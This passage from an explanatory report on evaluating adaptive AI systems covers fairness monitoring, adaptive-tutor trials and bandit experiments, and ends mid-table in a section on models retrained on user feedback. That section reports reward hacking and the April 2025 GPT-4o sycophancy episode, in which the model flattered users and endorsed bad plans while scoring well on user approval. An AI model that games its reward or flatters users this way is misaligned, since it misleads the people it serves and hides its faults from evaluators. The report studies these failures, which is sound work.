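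Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their training method on software that suggests the next word as people type. Online workers retyped tweets in African-American English or Standard American English, then said whether they would keep using the system. With the new method, the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85% for African-American English and fell slightly for Standard American English. The study measured stated intentions rather than actual departures, and the researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers weren't necessarily speakers of the dialect they typed. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for loans or criminal justice, where the people for whom the model makes the largest errors may not be in the groups that need protection. The method also gives extra weight to bad data, because a cluster of corrupted cases can look like a neglected minority.

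A simpler safeguard for evaluation is to weight each group by its share of sign-ups instead of its share of current users, which keeps the example's accuracy at 85%. The company should also report how many people in each group leave and ask a sample of them why they left.

### Fairness rules that backfire

A rule meant to protect a group can harm it later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank whose loans change its borrowers' credit scores. Repaying a loan raises a score and defaulting lowers it. The effect on a group's average score is

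average change = sum over all scores of (share of group with that score × chance of a loan × expected change for a borrower).

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 100. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank's loss from a default is larger relative to its gain from repayment, so it makes a profit on average only if that chance is above 80%. In a disadvantaged group of 1,000 people, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 300 have a 70% chance and 500 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

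| Share of the group that gets loans | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's most profitable choice) | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 70% | +3.5 |
| 90% | −1.5 |

A demographic parity rule requires a bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. If that rate is 50%, the rule helps the disadvantaged group. But if the bank lends to 90% of a much larger and richer group, it may make bad loans to the small group rather than give up good ones to the large group, which lowers the small group's average score. Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score. They also prove that the most profitable policy never lowers it, as long as every loan that is profitable for the bank also helps the borrower on average.

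That last result may make the unconstrained bank look better than it is. The model assumes that a refusal has no effect on an applicant's score, covers only one round of loans and treats the credit score as the measure of well-being. It also assumes that the bank knows how likely people are to repay. Liu and colleagues point out that a fairness rule is more likely to help if the bank underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay.

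Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank should instead maximise the group's later scores, subject to a limit on lost profit. Later researchers have worked on estimating such effects from data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a level the user chooses. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that learn from past decisions, reweight later outcomes to estimate the delayed effect, and use that estimate to make the next decision. These methods need records of what happened to people after each decision, so a bank that logs only its loan approvals can't use them.

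### Five years at a public employment agency

A system's fairness can also change without any known retraining. Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. Agency staff search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, review the results and send employers a shortlist.

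Over the whole period, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. An audit of these totals alone would have passed the system and missed gaps in shortlisting for some jobs. For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men made the shortlist, and for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men did. In both cases, women's rate was less than 80% of men's, a common benchmark for possible discrimination that comes from US employment guidelines. There was no such gap for part-time or low-paid jobs.

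The overall gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Both rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. Halving both rates would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so the rest of the fall needs another explanation. Galdón-Clavell can't tell whether the process became fairer.

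A single audit would have found a large gap in 2017 or a small one in 2022, but it would not have shown the trend. Galdón-Clavell therefore argues that the organisation using the system should evaluate it continuously, in addition to launch tests, periodic independent audits and incident investigations. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but the organisations that use these systems hold much of the necessary data.

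The argument for measuring more often is convincing, but monthly measurements in Barcelona would have shown the gap changing without explaining why. TalentClue doesn't disclose how it ranks candidates. It lets staff filter them by sex and age, but the agency doesn't record when they do so, what search terms are used, or which candidates are left out of the results.

### Missing group data

In the Barcelona records, 24% of entries don't give the candidate's gender. Suppose the same share was missing in 2022, split evenly between men and women. The 1.3-point gap would disappear if the agency had shortlisted women whose gender wasn't recorded about 5 points more often than other women, which the records don't rule out.

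Many companies have no demographic data, and some infer it from names or postcodes. Even a fairly good guess can hide a decline in a small group. Suppose the tutor's company has a rule that identifies 80% of pupils learning English but also wrongly labels 10% of everyone else as learning English. Of every 1,000 pupils, it labels 40 who are learning English and 95 who aren't. Accuracy in this mixed group falls by only about 2 points, although it has fallen by 10 for the pupils who are learning English.

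Asking a random sample of users which groups they belong to, and keeping their answers separate from the product's normal records, gives better labels and stores less personal data. Some users may refuse, and they may differ from those who answer. Some training methods don't use group labels, including the one in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). A company can take a similar approach to evaluation by looking for features shared by the users with the most errors, such as their device or language settings. Some users will have many errors by chance, so the company has to confirm any pattern on new cases.

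### Alarms on group gaps

The CUSUM chart can track a gap between groups as well as an error rate. Narla tested this in a simulation published in September 2026. The study covers 21 models on eight prediction tasks, including lending, healthcare and education. Narla first used software that sets a separate decision threshold for each group to bring their rates of positive predictions closer together. The chart then added up any amount by which the gap exceeded 0.1 plus a small allowance, and raised an alarm when the total grew large enough.

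Nine models triggered an alarm within two steps of deployment because the correction had never brought their gap below 0.1. Five met that limit at first and triggered an alarm seven or eight steps after the simulated gap began to grow. The other seven never triggered one. The gap of one of these seven reached about 0.13, but too late for the excess to build up.

Narla simulated drift rather than observing it in a live product. Each simulated gap moved 60% of the way back to its size before the correction, so the results depend on that choice, and the five later alarms all came from the same law school data. The simulation shows that the alarm can work, but not how often gaps between groups grow in practice. The nine early alarms may be the more useful result, since they came from corrections that a company might have assumed had worked.

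A real chart would also be noisier. If the tutor's company checks 100 answers a day, only about five come from pupils learning English, so a daily chart of their error rate would be almost useless. The company could check a larger share of this group's answers or update the chart monthly.

### Which gap matters

Researchers don't agree on which gap to monitor. A review described in *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics* found 63 fairness measures in 42 publications. When groups have different rates of the outcome, a model generally can't be well calibrated and have equal error rates for all of them. Measures conflicted for the surgical models, which were more accurate for women than for men. At the shared risk threshold, sensitivity was lower for women by 14 points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model. That would alarm a hospital that wants to catch complications,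 though the women's results might satisfy one that wants to avoid unnecessary extra care.

The right fairness measure depends on what people do with the system's output. If an alert brings extra care, a missed case is usually the main harm, so sensitivity matters most. If a flag leads to an investigation or a refused loan, false alarms matter more. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or reference, and that the choice of groups determines which differences an evaluator can see. Because a general chatbot has so many uses, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) decline to prescribe a single fair outcome in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They want companies that build products on such models to disclose information about their users and personalisation, and to evaluate the model, its use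 in decisions and its wider social effects.

Whichever gap a company chooses, it should also report each group's own results. In one of Narla's lending tests, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, close to equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. Only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in how the software balanced different errors. A lender that used those predictions would have closed the gap by turning away far more people in every group.

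## Evaluating adaptive tutoring systems

An adaptive tutor's main purpose is to help pupils learn, and a school can check whether it does by testing them without its help. But a poor result doesn't show which part of the tutor failed. If pupils who used a fractions tutor do no better than others, the tutor may have misjudged what they knew, set the wrong questions, or given bad explanations.

### Testing each layer separately

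Layered evaluation tests each step of a system's adaptation separately. *Layered evaluation of adaptive learning systems* (Brusilovsky, Karagiannidis and Sampson, 2004) separates a system's assessment of its user from its decision about how to adapt. *Layered evaluation of interactive adaptive systems* (Paramythis, Weibelzahl and Masthoff, 2010) divides the process into five steps: collecting data, interpreting them, modelling the current state, deciding on an adaptation and applying it.

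| Layer | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | When the tutor puts mastery at 95%, do 95% of those pupils know the skill? | A short paper test on the same day |
| Choice | Given a correct estimate, does the tutor set a suitable question? | Teachers judge its choices for pupils whose knowledge they have checked |
| Learning | Do pupils learn more than they otherwise would? | A randomised trial with an unaided test |

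Without the first two tests, it is easy to blame the wrong layer. A pupil whom the tutor rated as having mastered fractions in October may fail a test on them in December. Her teacher might reasonably think she forgot them, but she may never have known them, which a paper test in October would have shown. In that case the tutor's estimate was wrong, and extra revision sessions won't correct the estimate for the next pupil.

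A company can also discard a good component because another component doesn't make good use of it. Suppose it tries two learner models, each with the same two rules for ending practice, and these are the shares of pupils who pass an unaided test.

| | Ten questions for everyone | Stop at 95% mastery |
|---|---|---|
| Old learner model | 60% | 57% |
| New learner model | 60% | 68% |

Changing only the learner model produces no gain, because the ten-question rule ignores the model's estimate. Changing only the rule makes results worse, because the old model's errors now send some pupils on too early. Changing both adds eight points. The company would learn this only by randomly assigning pupils to all four combinations of old and new model and rule.

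Some trials compare methods of adapting to students. *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026) tested two ways of adapting the support students got, one based on Bayesian knowledge tracing and the other on reinforcement learning, which learns a rule from the results of its own choices. Both groups did better than a control group on later problems. The 35 students in the knowledge-tracing group averaged 72.3, against 65.7 for the 36 controls. The analysis accounted for differences between problems but apparently not for each student solving several, so the result is probably less certain than its p-value of 0.005 suggests.

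### One update of Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't. Take a pupil whose estimated probability of knowing how to add fractions is 0.69, with the same rates as in the earlier example: 10% for slips, 20% for lucky guesses and 10% for learning from each question. Before she answers the next question, the model predicts her chance of getting it right:

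0.69 × 0.90 + 0.31 × 0.20 ≈ 0.68

She gets it wrong. Either she knows the skill and slipped, or she doesn't know it and failed to guess. The probability that she knows it is now

0.69 × 0.10 / (0.69 × 0.10 + 0.31 × 0.80) ≈ 0.22.

The chance that the question also taught her the skill adds 10% of the remaining 0.78 and brings the estimate to 0.30, where it was before her last right answer.

Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so evaluators score the model on how well it predicts pupils' answers. They fit the model to some pupils and test it on others, using each pupil's earlier answers to predict the next one. One common measure is squared error. If the model gives a 68% chance of a right answer and the pupil gets it wrong, the squared error is 0.68² ≈ 0.46. Another measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which here is −ln(0.32)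 ≈ 1.1. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and would have been 3.0 if the model had given a 95% chance of a right answer. The third measure is AUC, the ranking measure used earlier.

Researchers often compare newer models on these measures, and the more complex models don't always do better. In *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing*, Pavlik and Eglington describe a way to find simple logistic regression models that predict better than two deep-learning methods.

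### Why better prediction need not mean better teaching

A model that predicts pupils' answers can score well largely by separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy and pupils get 90% of them right, while they get 40% of the hard ones right. A model that predicts those two figures for every pupil has an AUC of about 0.77. It can't show which pupils need more practice, because its predictions don't differ between pupils.

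AUC also doesn't measure the size of the mastery estimates, which determines when a pupil moves on. If an update raises every estimate of 0.90 to 0.96 and keeps the pupils in the same order, AUC for that skill doesn't change, but with a threshold of 0.95, all those pupils now stop practising. A model can also overestimate what only one group knows. If it overestimates slower pupils but ranks answers equally well among slower and faster pupils, a fairness check that compared the two groups' AUCs wouldn't detect this.

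A model can fit pupils' answers fairly well even when its assumptions about how they learn are wrong. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) used simulated pupils to show how a tutor that relies on such a model affects slower learners. They also showed the effect in the milder case where the assumptions are right but the model's parameters are averages across pupils.

### Slower learners and early mastery

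In the milder case, Doroudi and Brunskill gave slow learners a 5% chance of learning the skill from each question and fast learners a 30% chance. Both groups guessed right 20% of the time and slipped 20% of the time. Fitting one model to a mixture of the two groups gave a learning rate of about 10%. That is about twice the slow learners' true rate, so a few lucky guesses are enough to put them over the threshold.

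They then simulated 5,000 pupils of each kind under several rules for ending practice. The "extra questions" are those given after a pupil had learned the skill.

| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who hadn't learned | Fast learners who hadn't learned | Extra questions (slow, fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, 95% mastery | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0, 5.1 |
| Correct model for each group, 95% mastery | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6, 3.3 |
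| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4, 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9, 9.8 |

The adaptive tutor was still much fairer than one that set everybody the same number of questions. A fixed number would have given pupils about 46 unnecessary questions on average to get the gap between the groups as low as the single model did. The 5.5% error rate matters because courses contain many skills, even though it is close to the one mistake in twenty that a 95% threshold accepts. If the errors were independent, 43% of slow learners would have missed at least one of ten skills, compared with 3% of fast learners. Later skills also often depend on earlier ones.

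In the other simulation, pupils improved a little with every question instead of learning the skill in one step. Bayesian knowledge tracing can't represent gradual improvement, so the fitted model treated many wrong answers as slips, with a slip rate of 41%. When the model classed the skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group left the gap at 11 points. A model that assumed gradual improvement brought both groups to about 95%. When Doroudi and Brunskill tried that model on the pupils who learned in one step, nearly all of them learned the skill, but the slow learners got an average of 19 extra questions.

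These simulations cover a single skill and define a fair outcome as equal knowledge, however long it takes. A school might not want pupils who are already behind to spend time on 19 extra questions. The size of the gap in a real tutor depends on how much its pupils differ and how well the model fits them. Reading is one likely source of trouble, since a pupil who can't follow a word problem will look as though she can't add fractions. *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, by Stinar, Lee and colleagues, examines this problem.

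A company can check its tutor without knowing which pupils are slow learners. It gives all pupils a few more questions just after the tutor marks a skill as mastered, then compares those who reached mastery quickly with those who needed a lot of practice. Khan Academy did something similar when its rule for mastery was ten right answers in a row. According to Doroudi and Brunskill, pupils who had taken longer to get ten in a row were more likely to get the next question wrong.

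### Practice scores and unaided scores

A plot of pupils' scores in the tutor can be a misleading measure of learning, because the tutor decides who gets each question. Suppose 100 pupils start a new skill. Sixty are quick and get 70% of their first questions right, while the other forty get 30%, so the average is 54%. By the tenth question, every pupil has improved, but the quick pupils have moved on. The chart now shows only the remaining forty, so the average has fallen from 54% to 45%.

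The tutor also gives help, which raises students' scores whether or not they learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence, from an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The experiment covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions, about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

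During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model (GPT-4) but also had the correct solutions and teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers. Compared with the textbook group, practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

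*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most GPT Base users simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Asking the students wouldn't have exposed the harm to their learning, because those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

Neither version adapted from one session to the next, so the experiment is evidence about AI help in general. It covers one school, an early model and an exam taken minutes after practice. Adaptation could make the harm worse, because a learner model that counts copied answers as successes will end practice too early. A company should at least record whether each answer came before or after help, and have the learner model treat the two differently.

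### What the LearnLM trial measured

A trial at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025 shows how much an evaluation's result depends on the outcome measured. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics platform with 165 students aged 13 to 15. When students made a mistake, 91 of them got a prewritten hint and the other 74 got an online chat. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to approve.

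| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On the first two outcomes, both kinds of chat look far better than a hint. But a student who has just discussed a multiple-choice question with a tutor will often get it right without being able to answer another. On the next unit, human tutors' lead over hints fell from 26 points to under 5. LearnLM scored 5.5 points higher than human tutors there, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the trial does not establish whether it was better.

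Supervision also mattered. The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with at most a trivial change and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They stepped in most often to change the pace, because students got frustrated when LearnLM kept questioning them about an answer they already understood. Poor pacing is a failure in applying a decision, the last of the five steps in layered evaluation, and it could have hurt results if LearnLM had worked alone.

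The trial can't show whether tutoring improves as the tutor gets to know a student. LearnLM had no record of past sessions. The same student could also get a human tutor one day and LearnLM the next, so no one received either for long enough to measure a cumulative effect. Human tutors also said they had picked up ideas from LearnLM, which may have narrowed the difference between the two. The LearnLM team and Eedi suggest giving each student one kind of support for several months, followed by an external test.

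### Trials published in 2026

Several trials published in 2026 come closer to that, and one isolates the effect of adaptation. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which students at ten Taipei high schools learned Python for five months. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

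The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and ceiling, instead of the yes-or-no state used in Bayesian knowledge tracing. Beginners' programs almost never work the first time, often because of a typing error, so ordinary knowledge tracing would have shown no students learning. A language model instead estimated how many serious attempts a student had made, ignoring layout changes, and rated whether the student used the chat to ask for explanations or answers. The algorithm then simulated possible sequences of problems, chose the one with the best predicted result, assigned its first problem and repeated the process.

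The other trials compare a whole programme with what schools were already doing. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) studied Medly over four weeks of revision in English schools. Medly adjusts the difficulty of science questions to each student. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed remedial mathematics classes at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Some year groups used the AI tutor Khanmigo as part of Khan Academy, which sets exercises according to each pupil's latest test scores. For *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI asked teachers in Sierra Leone to use the chatbot Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Gemini isn't an adaptive tutor in the sense used here, but the trial's methods are a useful comparison.

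| Trial | Sample | Compared with | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 770 students | Same tutor, fixed order | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28) |
| Harrison and colleagues | 644 students | Students' own revision | 0.33 (0.18 to 0.48) |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 53 year groups | Usual remedial lessons | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 students | Usual lessons | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.49) |

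An effect of 0.15 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate it with six to nine months of schooling, but this assumes that students normally gain 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year.

The products can't be fairly ranked by this table because their figures come from different kinds of test. Medly's figure comes from a short test on the topic that students had just revised, while the Tennessee figure comes from a general mathematics test that the district gives to everyone. A few weeks' practice affects scores more on a narrow test than on a general one.

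The Taipei result is the best evidence here that adaptation itself helps. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the learner model from that of the rule for choosing problems, because the fixed order used neither. A simpler learner model with the same rule might have done as well. Chung and colleagues left out 277 of the 1,047 participants, for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. The two groups lost similar numbers, which makes a large bias less likely.

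### Designing a classroom trial

The test should come from someone with no stake in the result, and pupils should take it without the tutor's help. In Sierra Leone, an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. In the Medly trial, an AI marked the answers. The class teachers checked the marks and could change them, and they may have known who had used Medly. Some researchers build the test into the software and turn off its help, as in *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), a study of 123 pupils. Supervised exams also prevent students from using other AI tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used supervised exams in a trial with 7,200 students and found gains from tools that instructors had designed.

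A second test some weeks later shows whether the learning lasted. Such tests are still uncommon, but even a short delay can change the result. Oreopoulos and Low describe a companion experiment in one class, where AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right but had only a small and uncertain effect on a test a week later.

Assigning students individually, rather than by class, gives the most precise result. The margin of error was about 0.13 standard deviations in Taipei, where students were assigned individually, and 0.23 in Sierra Leone, where whole classes were assigned to use Gemini or not. The Sierra Leone trial had 1,763 students but was only about as precise as a simple trial with 290 individually assigned students. Individual assignment works when students practise alone. If the teacher plans lessons around the tutor or students share its hints, the school has to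 assign whole classes, and the researchers need more classes.

As with a holdout group, the main analysis should compare all students in the groups they were assigned to. In the Medly trial, the estimated benefit grew when the analysis included only students who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. Harrison and colleagues rightly don't treat that as the effect of using Medly more, because keen students answer more questions and would probably have done better anyway. Dropouts can also bias the estimate. The control group lost 33% of its students before the final test and the Medly group 28%. The trial understates Medly's benefit if the missing controls were mostly weak students, and overstates it if they were mostly strong.

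Pupils leave remedial programmes once they improve. By the last term of the Tennessee study, 40% of the pupils no longer had remedial lessons. Oreopoulos and Low kept these pupils in the analysis. Dropping them would have removed the pupils the programme had helped most, and made the remaining Khanmigo users look weaker than the remaining controls.

Researchers can then estimate the effect of actual use by dividing the effect of assignment by the difference in use that assignment caused. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the requested 12 hours. Dividing the assignment effect of 0.258 by 0.69 gives about 0.37, close to the published estimate of 0.38. But this calculation assumes that students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. The report's other estimate, 0.016 for each hour, implies about 0.19 for 12 hours, so the larger figure may be too high.

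Evaluators can also use usage records to see which part of a programme pupils received. In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. Pupils' gains were about what other research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. The trial therefore shows that practice on the platform helps a little, but it is weak evidence about how well Khanmigo teaches pupils who use it.

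Results can also differ sharply by prior attainment. In Taipei, beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations from adaptive ordering, while students with programming experience gained almost nothing. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more. The published trend there implies a benefit of about 0.06 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation below average and 0.45 for a student who started one above. The two programmes differ in too many ways to say why the patterns differ. A school that bought either programme to help its weakest pupils would need these figures more than the averages. Harrison and colleagues found no clear difference between disadvantaged students and others, but their interval was wide enough to include a substantial difference.

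Finally, the report has to say which version pupils used. In Sierra Leone, Gemini changed from 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise, which made no detectable difference to how often pupils wrote to it. Harrison and colleagues call such a product a "moving intervention" and propose running small randomised trials repeatedly, so that each new version gets its own estimate and researchers can combine the estimates. These trials are sensible for a first signal, but they don't replace a long trial. Harrison and colleagues also point out that a new version isn't always a new treatment, since the teaching method may stay the same when the underlying model changes.

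### When a bandit runs the experiment

A bandit algorithm, like the hint-choosing tutor described earlier, sends more pupils to whichever version seems better so far. More pupils benefit, but the company learns less about the other version.

Suppose 400 pupils each get one of two kinds of hint, and 60% succeed with the first and 70% with the second. With an even split, about 260 pupils succeed, and the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points. If a bandit algorithm gives the better hint to 360 of them, about 276 succeed, but only 40 pupils get the other hint, and the standard error rises to 8.1 points. The chance of detecting the difference in an ordinary significance test falls from about 56% to 23%. With the uneven split, it would take nearly 1,200 pupils to match the precision of the even split.

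This arithmetic treats the split as fixed in advance. A real bandit adjusts the split based on the results, which also biases the averages, so they need the corrections for adaptively collected data described earlier. Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019) measured the combined effect in *Statistical Consequences of Using Multi-armed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, using simulations and data from past educational experiments. Bandits improved average results for students, but reaching an 80% chance of detecting a real difference could take at least twice as many students, and false positives were about twice as common as they should have been. Starting the algorithm with optimistic assumptions about every version, so that it keeps trying each for longer, recovered some of the lost power with only slightly worse results for students.

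Whether to give up some precision to help the current pupils depends on how the company will use the result. If it is choosing between two wordings of a hint that it will replace next month, helping those pupils may matter more than a precise estimate. If the result will decide what thousands of schools use for years, splitting pupils evenly between the versions is better, because a wrong conclusion would harm far more pupils than the experiment does.

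A bandit needs results quickly, which is a further difficulty in education because learning takes time to show. The company will be tempted to reward the algorithm when a student answers the next question in the tutor correctly. In the Turkish school, a bandit that used practice grades to choose between GPT Base and textbooks would have sent most students to GPT Base, even though it lowered their exam scores.

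## Evaluating models retrained on user feedback

When a company retrains a model on users' reactions, the model can pick up behaviour that nobody wrote or expected, whereas a bandit algorithm can only choose among hints that somebody has already written. One danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

### From a keystroke to a new release

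The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward that trains it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

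so training favours making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Every two hours or less, Cursor released a new version, recorded what programmers accepted and updated the weights again.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Making fewer bad suggestions is still a benefit, because they distract users, but the acceptance rate alone would make the model look much better at writing code.

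Errors can enter at every step of such a cycle.

| Step | In a coding assistant | How an error gets in |
|---|---|---|
| User action | A programmer keeps an edit, deletes it or complains | She keeps code with a bug she hasn't noticed |
| Reward | Software turns her action into a number | It leaves out some failures or counts politeness as approval |
| Weight update | Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely | The model learns a shortcut |
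| Test | The company runs fixed tasks and a trial with some users | The trial uses the same signal as the reward |
| Release | The new version goes to everyone | Its faults shape the next round of data |

The company can't test a new version just by reusing users' reactions to the old one. If a user wrote "that didn't help" after one answer, nobody knows what she would have written after a different one. In *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, Zhao and Jiang (2026) therefore use logs only to predict how users reacted to the answers they did get. Their predictor was right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They still recommend a human or live test before release, because a new version's answers may differ from those in the log.

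### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, such as correctness and safety. The update it examines added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed memory and how recent the data were. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

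The update did well on OpenAI's fixed tests and in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the updated version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers, who chat with each candidate before release, thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were working on the problem and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

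Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its excessive praise and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, but going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A test that compared the April update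 only with its predecessor would therefore have understated the sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would value hands-on testing more, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

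In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI graded replies for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The live results are encouraging, but a grade used in training is no longer an independent check, because a model can learn to satisfy the grader. OpenAI also kept using user signals, such as when people switch models, to train the system that decides which version of GPT-5 should answer.

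In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Why the A/B test missed it

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, and in 200 of them the user proposes a bad plan. Users approve of 50% of replies that criticise their plan and 90% of replies that endorse it. In the other 800 conversations, they approve of 80% of replies, whichever version of the chatbot they get.

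| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises the bad plan | 160 | 40 |
| Endorses the bad plan | 40 | 160 |
| Approval across all 1,000 conversations | 75.6% | 80.4% |

The new version's approval rises by almost five points, while its endorsements of bad plans rise from 4% to 16%. Random assignment correctly shows that the update raises approval, but approval is the wrong outcome to measure, so testing more users would only make the company more confident in the result. Independent graders would have found the increase in bad endorsements if they had scored the same conversations.

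A similar problem appeared at Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart emoji. The model looked like an excellent test at first, because across ten earlier chatbots its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live use. But Meta hadn't trained any of those chatbots directly to earn hearts, as it did later when it added the prediction to the reward.

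| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
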